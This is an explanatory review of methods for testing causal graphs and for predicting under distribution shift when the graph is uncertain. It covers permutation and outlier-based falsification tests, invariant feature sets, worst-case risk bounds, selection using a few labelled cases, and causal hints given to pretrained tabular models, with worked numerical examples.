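The number of implied independences that fail is a poor measure of a graph's quality. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) tested accepted graphs for three real datasets at the 5% level. The tests rejected 8% of the implied independences for the protein data, 22% for a network of web services and 50% for the car data. Hidden confounding or mistakes in the accepted graphs could explain these rejections, but so could errors in the tests. In some simulations,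 tests wrongly rejected up to 20% of the true graph's independences, even after standard corrections for multiple testing.

Eulig and colleagues compare a causal graph with copies of itself whose variable names they have shuffled. Each copy implies the same number of independences, with the same numbers of variables held fixed, so the tests should be about equally error-prone. The p-value is the share of copies that violate no more independences than the original. A small value means the graph fits the data better than most of the shuffled copies, and a value above the chosen threshold counts as falsification.

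In the four-variable example, the graph with cough as a third parent violates two of its three independences when the tests are perfect. Half of the 24 ways to assign the names violate no more than two, so the p-value is 0.5. But the true graph doesn't pass at the 5% level either. Swapping smoking and asbestos leaves its implications unchanged, so two of the 24 assignments fit perfectly and the p-value is 0.08. Eulig and colleagues first calculate the share of relabelled copies that imply the same independences as the original, and treat the graph as testable only if this share is small.

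The test mainly detects graphs with many errors. Eulig and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from random graphs with 10 to 30 variables, then corrupted the graphs by adding, removing and reversing arrows. On average, the test falsified a graph only when it had at least 1.5 times as many errors as true arrows, or 30 errors for a graph with 20 arrows. On the three real datasets, half as many errors as arrows were enough, which is about ten errors for the protein graph with its 19 arrows. A graph with one or two wrong parents for the target would therefore usually pass.

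Graphs from discovery algorithms need extra care because they may have been fitted to the same independences that the test checks. Eulig and colleagues used half of the protein data to infer graphs and the other half to test them. The graphs from NOTEARS and another algorithm, CAM, were not significantly better than random, while LiNGAM's graph passed.

### The same relation in every environment

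With data from several environments, an analyst can check more directly whether the target's distribution given the whole parent set stays the same across them. The analyst can use the residual comparison from invariant causal prediction, but only on the whole set, because true parents can fail when tested one at a time.

A rejection can have several explanations. The table uses the linear models from earlier sections, with two towns of equal size. In each row, the towns' mean residuals differ by about 0.3.

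| Explanation | Difference between the towns | What could help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parent | Average asbestos exposure differs by 0.3 | Record asbestos exposure and test again |
| Hidden confounder | Average poverty differs by 0.63 | Record poverty and test again |
| Noisy proxy | Average long-term blood pressure differs by 1.07 | Take repeated readings from some patients |
| Changed mechanism | Doctors in one town score the same illness 0.3 higher | Have doctors from both towns score the same patients |
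| Effect listed as a parent | A virus raises everyone's cough in one town by 0.63 | Remove cough and test again |

Omitting a parent or listing an effect as a parent is a mistake in the choice of features, but if the mechanism has changed, even the correct parent set fails.

A wrong parent set can pass a test because the environments differ too little. The set of smoking and cough passed when the invented towns differed only by a tobacco tax. A set that omits asbestos also passes if every town in the data has the same asbestos exposure.

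The test can also lack power. Suppose smoking is the only listed parent, asbestos is unrecorded and unrelated to smoking, and each town supplies 400 patients. The residuals have variance 2, and a test of their means at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28. If average asbestos exposure differs by 0.1, the test detects the difference in about 17% of samples, and reaching 80% would take about 3,100 patients per town. A small difference in the training data doesn't rule out a large shift later, and if exposure shifts by 3, the risk rises from 2 to 11.

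With very large samples, the test can reject a set because of a trivial difference. With 100,000 patients per town, it would detect a difference of 0.02 almost 90% of the time, even though that difference adds only about 0.0001 to the risk in the pooled data. Analysts should therefore report the estimated difference and its uncertainty as well as the p-value.

### Learning from a single extreme event

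In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) apply a similar idea to a single unusual observation. They assume that an extreme event begins when the mechanism of one or more variables changes, while every other variable still responds to its parents as usual. If the graph is right, those other variables should have ordinary values given the values of their parents.

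Suppose a patient's disease severity normally equals smoking plus noise of variance 1. Something outside the model raises the patient's smoking to 5 standard deviations above average, and severity is then measured at 5. Under the correct graph, in which smoking affects disease, the expected severity is 5. If an analyst has instead drawn the arrow from disease to smoking, the graph implies that raising smoking doesn't change severity. A severity of 5 or more would then occur in only about 1 in 5,000 patients, so the analyst can reject that graph. Ordinary records of these two variables could not have revealed the mistake, because both graphs fit them equally well.

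The analyst does not need to know where the event began if the number of mechanisms that changed has a known limit. The test leaves out each possible group of starting variables in turn and uses the largest p-value. In this example, the test rejects the wrong graph whichever variable is left out. The test's guarantee does not hold if the analyst selected the event because it looked extreme, which may be hard to avoid in practice.

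Orchard and colleagues prove that their tests can detect two kinds of error in the parent sets of variables that the event affects. The first is giving a variable no parents, or only parents that the event does not affect. The second is listing a variable's own effects as its parents. Both are easier to detect when the event is stronger. The second is harder to detect when a cause almost completely determines its effect, because the cause and effect are then about equally extreme. The guarantees do not cover errors elsewhere in the graph.

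In the permutation test on data from a web shop's software, the graph made by reversing the map of service calls did better than random in every scenario. The outlier tests rejected this graph more often than chance would explain, and when traffic was heavy they rejected it for almost all the tested events. A graph can therefore contain useful information and still be wrong. However, the versions of the outlier tests used here guarantee a low false-positive rate only if the true graph has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A network of services may well violate this condition, so some rejections could be false alarms.

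For measurements from the light tunnel, the outlier tests rejected the published graph no more often than expected by chance. However, these versions were less powerful than the alternatives in simulations, which weakens the support this result gives the graph. Orchard and colleagues also tried rejecting any graph that was not Markov equivalent to the output of the discovery algorithm GRaSP. In simulations, this rule rejected nearly every graph, including the true one.

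### Checking an algorithm against itself

If an algorithm produced the parent set, the analyst can rerun the algorithm on overlapping subsets of the variables. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) shows that with unlimited data, the resulting graphs must be compatible if the algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset. Suppose every test is correct except one, which wrongly finds smoking and cough independent when nothing is held fixed. This is the mistake that earlier led PC to list cough as a parent.

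| Variables given to PC | What PC returns |
|---|---|
| Smoking, asbestos, disease | smoking → disease ← asbestos |
| Asbestos, disease, cough | asbestos – disease – cough, where disease is not a collider |
| Smoking, disease, cough | smoking → disease ← cough |

The first two results imply that the disease causes cough, since asbestos causes the disease and the disease is not a collider between asbestos and cough. In the third result, cough causes the disease. At least one of the three must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which.

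Faller and colleagues turned the amount of contradiction into a score and tested it with RCD, a relative of LiNGAM that allows for hidden confounders. Across 100 simulated datasets, more contradiction was associated with more errors in the full graph. The partial correlation, adjusted for the density of the true graph, was 0.52, so the score accounts for roughly a quarter of the remaining variation in errors. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they got the better setting for 68% of the datasets and the worse one for 28%, with ties in the rest.

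The score evaluates the algorithm, not a particular graph. An algorithm's graph for a subset of the variables may contradict its full graph even when the full graph is correct. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for an acceptable score. An algorithm can also be consistent but wrong. In one of their examples, an algorithm sorts variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each one is, and draws an arrow and a hidden common cause between every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other, even if the order is entirely wrong.

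PC's coherency score, which compares its test results with its final graph, takes less computation because it needs no further runs. Faltenbacher and colleagues suggest calculating it on increasingly large parts of the data. If the only problem is too little data, the score should approach 1 as the sample grows. In their ring of four variables with hidden common causes, it averaged 0.85 with both 100 and 10,000 observations, which points to a violated assumption. But the score may not reveal widespread confounding. If every pair of variables has a hidden common cause, PC keeps every link, and its graph implies no independence that the tests could contradict.

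### When two graphs pass the same tests

None of these checks can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs without data from an intervention or a change of environment. For example, smoking → disease → cough and smoking ← disease ← cough give the disease different parents but imply the same independences, so any dataset violates the same ones for both graphs. The permutation test gives both the same p-value, and PC cannot distinguish them on the full data or on any subset.

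An intervention can distinguish between the two earlier linear models that produce the same joint distribution of smoking, severity and cough. A medicine that lowers everyone's cough by 3 would leave severity unchanged if the disease causes cough, but reduce it by 2 if cough causes the disease. A randomised trial with about ten patients in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

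Oates and colleagues point out that a single arrow from an expert can also separate graphs that the data can't. If the expert knows that smoking causes the disease, only the first of the Markov equivalent graphs remains. But an expert who wrongly draws an arrow from cough to the disease leaves only the second, and no test of its implied independences can expose the mistake.

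## Predicting under shift without one trusted graph

When several graphs remain after testing, the analyst can rely on what those graphs have in common, or on other information, such as a few patients from the new hospital whose diagnoses are known. Some methods guarantee a fixed risk but assume a lot about what will shift, while others treat the causal graph only as a hint and guarantee little.

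### Invariant sets instead of exact parents

A predictor's features need not be the target's exact parents, as long as the target has the same relation to them in the old and new environments. Without hidden confounders, the largest set of such features is the stable blanket, which leaves out only the target's direct effects whose mechanisms shift and everything downstream of them. Pfister and colleagues introduced the stable blanket in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2021).

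Suppose smoking causes the disease, and the disease raises a blood marker and causes cough. Diet also affects the marker, and people who cough take cough syrup. In a linear version,

Y = X + e

B = Y + D + n

C = Y + w

M = C + v

where Y is severity, X smoking, B the marker, D diet, C cough and M syrup. X, D and the noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. If a virus shifts everyone's cough by d, the analyst deletes cough and syrup and keeps smoking, the marker and diet.

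| Features used | Risk in training | After cough shifts by d |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking (the only parent) | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking and marker | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Smoking, marker and diet (stable blanket) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stable blanket and syrup | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.04d² |
| All five features | 0.33 | 0.33 + 0.11d² |

Diet has no effect on the disease, but it explains part of the marker, so including it makes the marker more informative. Syrup must be excluded because it carries the shift in cough into the predictions. The stable blanket predicts better than the all-feature predictor once d exceeds about 1.22.

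The analyst still has to know which effects shift. If the laboratory changes its test and the marker rises by b, the risk of the supposedly stable set becomes 0.5 + b²/4. With hidden confounders, there may also no longer be a single largest invariant set. Kostin and colleagues note that with d features there can be as many as 2^(d/4) maximal sets, or 1,024 for 40 features, even when the analyst knows the graph and the shifts.

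*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane et al., 2018) uses unlabelled data from the new environment instead of a known graph. In these data, the target is missing. The method adds the environment to the graph as a variable and tests for independences in the available data. A logic program then checks whether the target is independent of the environment given a candidate set of features in every graph compatible with the test results. If no set passes, the method makes no prediction.

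For example, suppose a new hospital supplies records of smoking and cough but no diagnoses, and the analyst knows that the disease causes cough. If people who smoke the same amount cough equally in both hospitals, the mechanisms of the disease and of cough are probably unchanged, because a change in either would normally alter the cough records. The analyst can then use both features to predict severity. This reasoning assumes faithfulness, which here means that changes in the two mechanisms don't cancel out. If severity rose by 1 at every level of smoking while patients under-reported their cough by 1, the records would look the same and every prediction would be too low by 1.

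An invariant set offers no protection when the target's own mechanism changes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, show that unlabelled data can sometimes correct for this too, if some effect of the target keeps its mechanism. In the invented towns, 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people cough. If a share p of smokers in a new town are ill, the share of smokers who cough is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so

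p = (share who cough − 0.2) / 0.6

If 35% of the smokers in the new town cough, the analyst can infer without any diagnoses from there that 25% of the town's smokers are ill, compared with 20% in the training data.

The correction fails if the analyst wrongly assumes that cough is a stable effect. When the winter virus makes half of all healthy people cough, 56% of smokers cough, and the formula gives an illness rate of 60% among smokers, although the true rate is still 20%. A predictor based on smoking alone would have given the right rate. Goddard and Xiang's algorithm compares training environments to look for suitable features. They report that it outperformed standard and invariance-based methods on simulated data and on measurements from the light tunnel.

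### Bounds on a risk that the data leave open

Sometimes the analyst knows part of the graph, but this knowledge and the data do not determine how well a predictor will do in the new environment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a method for bounding a classifier's error there by computing the largest error that remains possible. The method uses labelled data from the source environments and a causal graph that marks hidden common causes and the mechanisms that may differ in the new environment.

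In one of their examples, ten yes-or-no features cause a yes-or-no target. A hidden variable affects both the target and another feature, W. A feature called Z copies the target 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms of the ten causes and of W may change. The last column of the table adds the largest error these changes could produce, which follows from the graph and the equations.

| Classifier uses | Error, first source | Error, second source | Error, new environment | Largest possible error |
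|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | Up to 100% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

The published errors differ by up to about two points from the exact values implied by the equations. The classifier that uses W is the most accurate in the source environments but the least accurate in the new one. The causal classifier has the same error in every environment, but a classifier that uses only Z has a lower error in each of them and half the worst-case error. Z differs from the target only when it copies W, which happens 10% of the time, so no change in the causes or in W can raise the error of the Z classifier above 10%.

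To compute bounds in general, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace each hidden influence with a finite list of response types. Suppose there is one yes-or-no feature X, a yes-or-no target Y, and a hidden common cause. Each case then belongs to one of four types: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. The four types and two values of X make eight combinations, each with an unknown probability. The source data constrain these probabilities, and two environments that share a mechanism must have the same distribution of response types for it. The method then searches for the probabilities that meet these constraints and maximize the classifier's error in the new environment.

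The worst-case error can be high even for a classifier that does well in both sources. In their version of this example, the new environment shares Y's mechanism with one source and X's mechanism with the other. A classifier that always predicts the opposite of X has an error of about 11% in the first source and 6% in the second, but solving the maximisation with their equations gives a worst case of about 96% in the new environment. Every mechanism in the new environment appears in at least one source, but the hidden common cause could combine the two mechanisms in a way that neither source shows.

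Listing every response type soon becomes impractical, because k yes-or-no parents give 2^(2^k) types, or 65,536 for four parents. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore use neural networks that share parameters wherever two environments share a mechanism, and search for the worst case with gradient-based optimisation. They also propose an iterative procedure, Causal Robust Optimization, that looks for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

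Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study linear models with expert-supplied limits on the size of the shifts. The robust risk is the worst-case risk over those shifts. It is only partially identified when models that fit the training data equally well give different values for it. Jalaldoust and colleagues describe the result as a tight lower bound on the risk of any predictor.

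The earlier model of smoking and hidden poverty shows how such a calculation works. If the prediction is bX, the true effect of smoking is β, and a price change moves everyone's smoking by s, the risk is

1.5 + 2(1.5 − b)² + (β − b)²s²

The training data determine everything here except β and s. Suppose experts agree that β lies between 0.5 and 2 and that s lies between −2 and 2. The analyst can then choose the b with the lowest risk over all these possibilities.

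| Slope b | Risk in training | Worst risk over all permitted β and s | Worst risk if β is in fact 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true effect) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 7/6 (best if β is known to be 1) | 1.72 | 4.5 | 1.83 |
| 1.25 (best if β is unknown) | 1.63 | 3.88 | 1.88 |
| 1.5 (regression) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The cautious slope of 1.25 performs almost as well as the slope an analyst would choose knowing the true effect. The analyst mainly loses the ability to promise a low risk, because the guarantee is 3.88 instead of 1.83. If the experts could narrow β to between 0.9 and 1.1, the best slope would be 1.1 and the guarantee 1.98. Training environments in which tobacco prices varied could identify β, as in anchor regression with a very large penalty. The guarantee no longer holds if the experts' range is wrong.

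### Choosing with a few labelled patients

A bound has to cover every possible future environment, but an analyst who already has some labelled patient data from the new hospital needs a predictor only for that hospital. Kostin and colleagues study how much such labels help when the analyst has used causal knowledge to list candidate feature sets.

One example is a graph of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how one of the symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether the other symptom shifts too. If it does, the two causes are the only safe set of features, but otherwise the analyst should add that symptom. The candidate sets are therefore the two causes alone, the two causes plus that symptom, and, as a fallback, all four features.

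The linear version is the four-feature model from earlier. After a shift of size t, the risk is 1 for the causes alone, 0.5 with the stable symptom added, and 1/3 + t²/9 for all four features. A candidate's margin, Δ, is its risk in the new population minus that of the best candidate. The margin between the stable set and all four features is |t²/9 − 1/6|.

| Shift t | Better candidate | Margin Δ | 1/Δ |
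|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four features | 0.167 | 6 |
| 1 | All four features | 0.056 | 18 |
| 1.2 | All four features | 0.007 | 150 |
| 2 | Causes and stable symptom | 0.278 | 4 |
| 4 | Causes and stable symptom | 1.611 | 0.6 |

The last column matters because the number of labelled patients needed to choose between two candidates is of order 1/Δ. Suppose the better candidate is the best linear predictor in the new population, with noise variance σ², and the analyst compares the two candidates' squared errors on the same n patients. The average difference has expectation Δ and, when Δ is small, a standard deviation of about 2σ√(Δ/n). The expected difference exceeds this standard deviation once n exceeds roughly 4σ²/Δ.

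With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to look good by luck. Kostin and colleagues show that a margin of order log(number of candidates)/n is enough for their procedure to reach the risk of the best candidate, provided that candidate's risk is close to the best possible and source data are plentiful. The result also requires bounded data and at least as many labelled patients as features, up to a logarithmic factor.

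When the margin Δ is so small that n is below a constant times 1/Δ, no method can reliably tell which of two candidates is better, because a population that favors one produces nearly the same data as a population that favors the other. Kostin and colleagues prove that any rule for picking one of the two has, in some populations, a fixed chance of picking the worse one. Even a method that blends the candidates or ignores them has, in some population, a fixed chance of exceeding the lowest possible risk by at least Δ/8. The proof covers only two candidates, and whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists remains open. The practical harm is limited, because when the margin is too small to detect, picking the worse candidate adds little risk.

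Their procedure splits the labelled patients into two halves and works as follows.

1. It fits each candidate to the source data, and fits a separate model to the first half of the labelled patients.
2. It discards candidates whose predictions are too far from those of the separate model. If none remains, it returns the separate model.
3. On the second half, it computes a weighted average of the remaining candidates and discards those too far from the average.
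4. It repeats the third step until no more candidates drop out, and returns the average. If every candidate would drop out, it returns the one closest to the average.

The second step protects against negative transfer, where using source data makes predictions worse than using the labelled patients alone. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled patients lacks this protection, and its guarantee contains the square root of log(number of candidates)/n. With 512 candidates and 60 labelled patients, that term is 0.32, ignoring constants, compared with 0.10 without the square root.

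Simulations of the skin-cancer model used only four or eight labelled patients. Under small shifts the procedure stayed close to the all-feature predictor, and under large shifts it moved to the stable set (the causes and the stable symptom), even when the list contained all 16 possible feature sets. Under medium shifts with four patients, it did worse than the stable set, and longer lists made the loss larger. The loss was smaller with eight patients.

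Causal knowledge is useful here because it can shorten the list, but it doesn't always. Kostin and colleagues prove that, to contain the best feature set for every permitted shift, a list may have to include more than half of all possible sets, even when the analyst knows the whole graph, all but one of the features are parents, and only one known variable shifts. With ten features, that is at least 513 sets.

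The procedure was also tested on real data from the light tunnel, with three source environments of 10,000 measurements each and a new environment with a strong shift. The candidates were the sets that passed ICP's invariance test. The predictor trained on the pooled sources had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP's intersection. The procedure had a low error with few labels, and as the number of labels grew, it did better than picking the candidate that looked best.

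A second test used images from the tunnel and 21 candidate models. Picking the candidate that looked best led to negative transfer. As labels accumulated, only the new procedure successfully moved from the best candidate towards the model trained on labelled images. On gene activity in human cells, ICP accepted no feature set, probably because of hidden confounding, so the researchers had to use all 512 subsets of nine genes, which gave the method no causal knowledge.

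The guarantee doesn't strictly cover these experiments. Two constants determine what distance the procedure treats as too large, and Kostin and colleagues chose them by a rule that worked well in practice but may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

### Graphs and orders as hints to a model

Another approach is to give causal knowledge to a large pretrained model, which can weigh it against the data. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 1.6 million simulated datasets to predict the effects of interventions. For each ordered pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first is known to be a direct or indirect cause of the second, −1 if it is known not to be, and 0 if this is unknown. Many of the −1 entries can be filled in from time order alone.

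The model is a transformer, a neural network that builds its description of each variable by drawing on the others to varying degrees. The entries adjust these degrees by adding a bonus for a known cause and a penalty for a known non-cause, and they make no adjustment for an unknown relation. The network learns the size of the bonus and penalty during training. Reuter and colleagues also tried blocking known non-causes completely, but this worked less well than penalizing them.

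With two variables, the effect of a wrong causal hint is easy to calculate. Suppose T causes Y, with Y = 0.25T plus normal noise, so the data can't show which variable causes the other. Without a hint, the model averages the two possibilities and predicts that setting T to t changes Y by 0.125t on average. With the right hint it predicts 0.25t. With the wrong hint it predicts no change, because setting T would not affect Y if Y caused T. The squared error is 0.0625t² with the wrong hint and 0.0156t² with no hint. Giving a hint therefore lowers the expected squared error only when the user is more than 75% sure of it.

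Larger graphs showed the same pattern. On 100,000 simulated datasets, reversing the sign of some entries quickly made the predictions much worse, while replacing the same entries with 0 did so only gradually. Reuter and colleagues conclude that users who are unsure about a relation should leave it blank instead of guessing.

Correct hints helped less than one might expect on simulated data, and mostly when an intervention changed the target's distribution a lot. The benefit was clearer on datasets that combine real patient or employment records with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. The table shows the error in the estimated average effect as a share of the true effect.

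| Dataset | Trained for ordinary prediction | No hints | Correct partial hints | CausalPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| ACIC | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CPS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| PSID | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.22 |

Hints reduced the error on three of the four datasets. The exception was PSID, which has very few treated people, but hints helped there too after the researchers balanced the two groups. CausalPFN, another pretrained model, always assumes the recorded features include every confounder. That assumption is true in these datasets, and CausalPFN was far more accurate than the researchers' own model. On simulated data that violated the assumption, their model did much better. The tests concern the effects of interventions without hidden variables, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction in a new hospital.

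*Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction* (Xu, Mameche and Vreeken, 2026) comes closer to that question. Its model, TabOrder, learns an order of the variables from the data and predicts each variable only from earlier ones. It trains by filling in hidden entries, so it favours orders in which the earlier variables predict the later ones well. For some types of nonlinear relation with independent noise and no hidden common causes, the best order under this criterion is a correct causal order. This criterion would not help with the linear, normally distributed models used earlier, where both directions fit equally well.

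Xu and colleagues tested TabOrder on a chain X → Y → Z, predicting Y after the mechanism of Z had changed for half of the test cases. Two models that used every feature, XGBoost and the pretrained network TabPFN, became much less accurate, while TabOrder remained fairly accurate. But when they forced TabOrder to use wrong orders, its predictions of missing values got steadily worse as the orders moved further from the true one. On the protein data, the order TabOrder learned had a divergence score of 0.21 from the published graph, which apparently means that about a fifth of the graph's arrows contradicted the learned order.

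*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents a related method that avoids committing to one type of causal structure. It considers three structures, each of which requires a different independence between features, target and environment. Kaur and colleagues had shown that no single constraint of this kind suits all datasets. The method measures how badly the model violates each constraint and gives more weight to the one the model can satisfy while still predicting well. Behnam and Wang report that performance declines gradually when the assumed structure is wrong. The weights can be informative only if the training environments differ enough, because a model can satisfy all three constraints when the environments are nearly identical.

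### What caution costs when the graph was right

Distrusting a graph that turns out to be correct has drawbacks, which differ by method. The table uses the examples above, whose models and units differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Compared with using all features | Cost if the graph was right |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant set | Risk of 0.5 under any shift in cough, against 0.33 + 0.11d² | Risk of 1 instead of 0.5 if the analyst can't confirm that the marker is stable and uses smoking alone |
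| Worst case over possible models | Guaranteed risk of 3.88 against 5.5, but 1.63 against 1.5 in training | Worst risk of 1.88 instead of 1.83, and a much weaker guarantee |
| Selection with labelled patients | Can fall back on all features when the shift is small | The labelled patients, and a risk above 0.5 under medium shifts if there are too few |
| Hints to a pretrained model | Lower error than the ordinary prediction model on three of four datasets | Little loss compared with a model that always receives the full graph, but much less accurate than a specialised model whose assumption holds |

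Of these methods, only selection can show from data in the new environment that the all-feature predictor is best. This matters for tasks like the sixteen that Nastl and Hardt studied, where the all-feature predictor did at least as well as the causal ones. On such tasks, a stable blanket would lose accuracy if the effects it excludes hardly shift. But selection can't start until some outcomes in the new environment are known, which takes five years for a target such as five-year survival.
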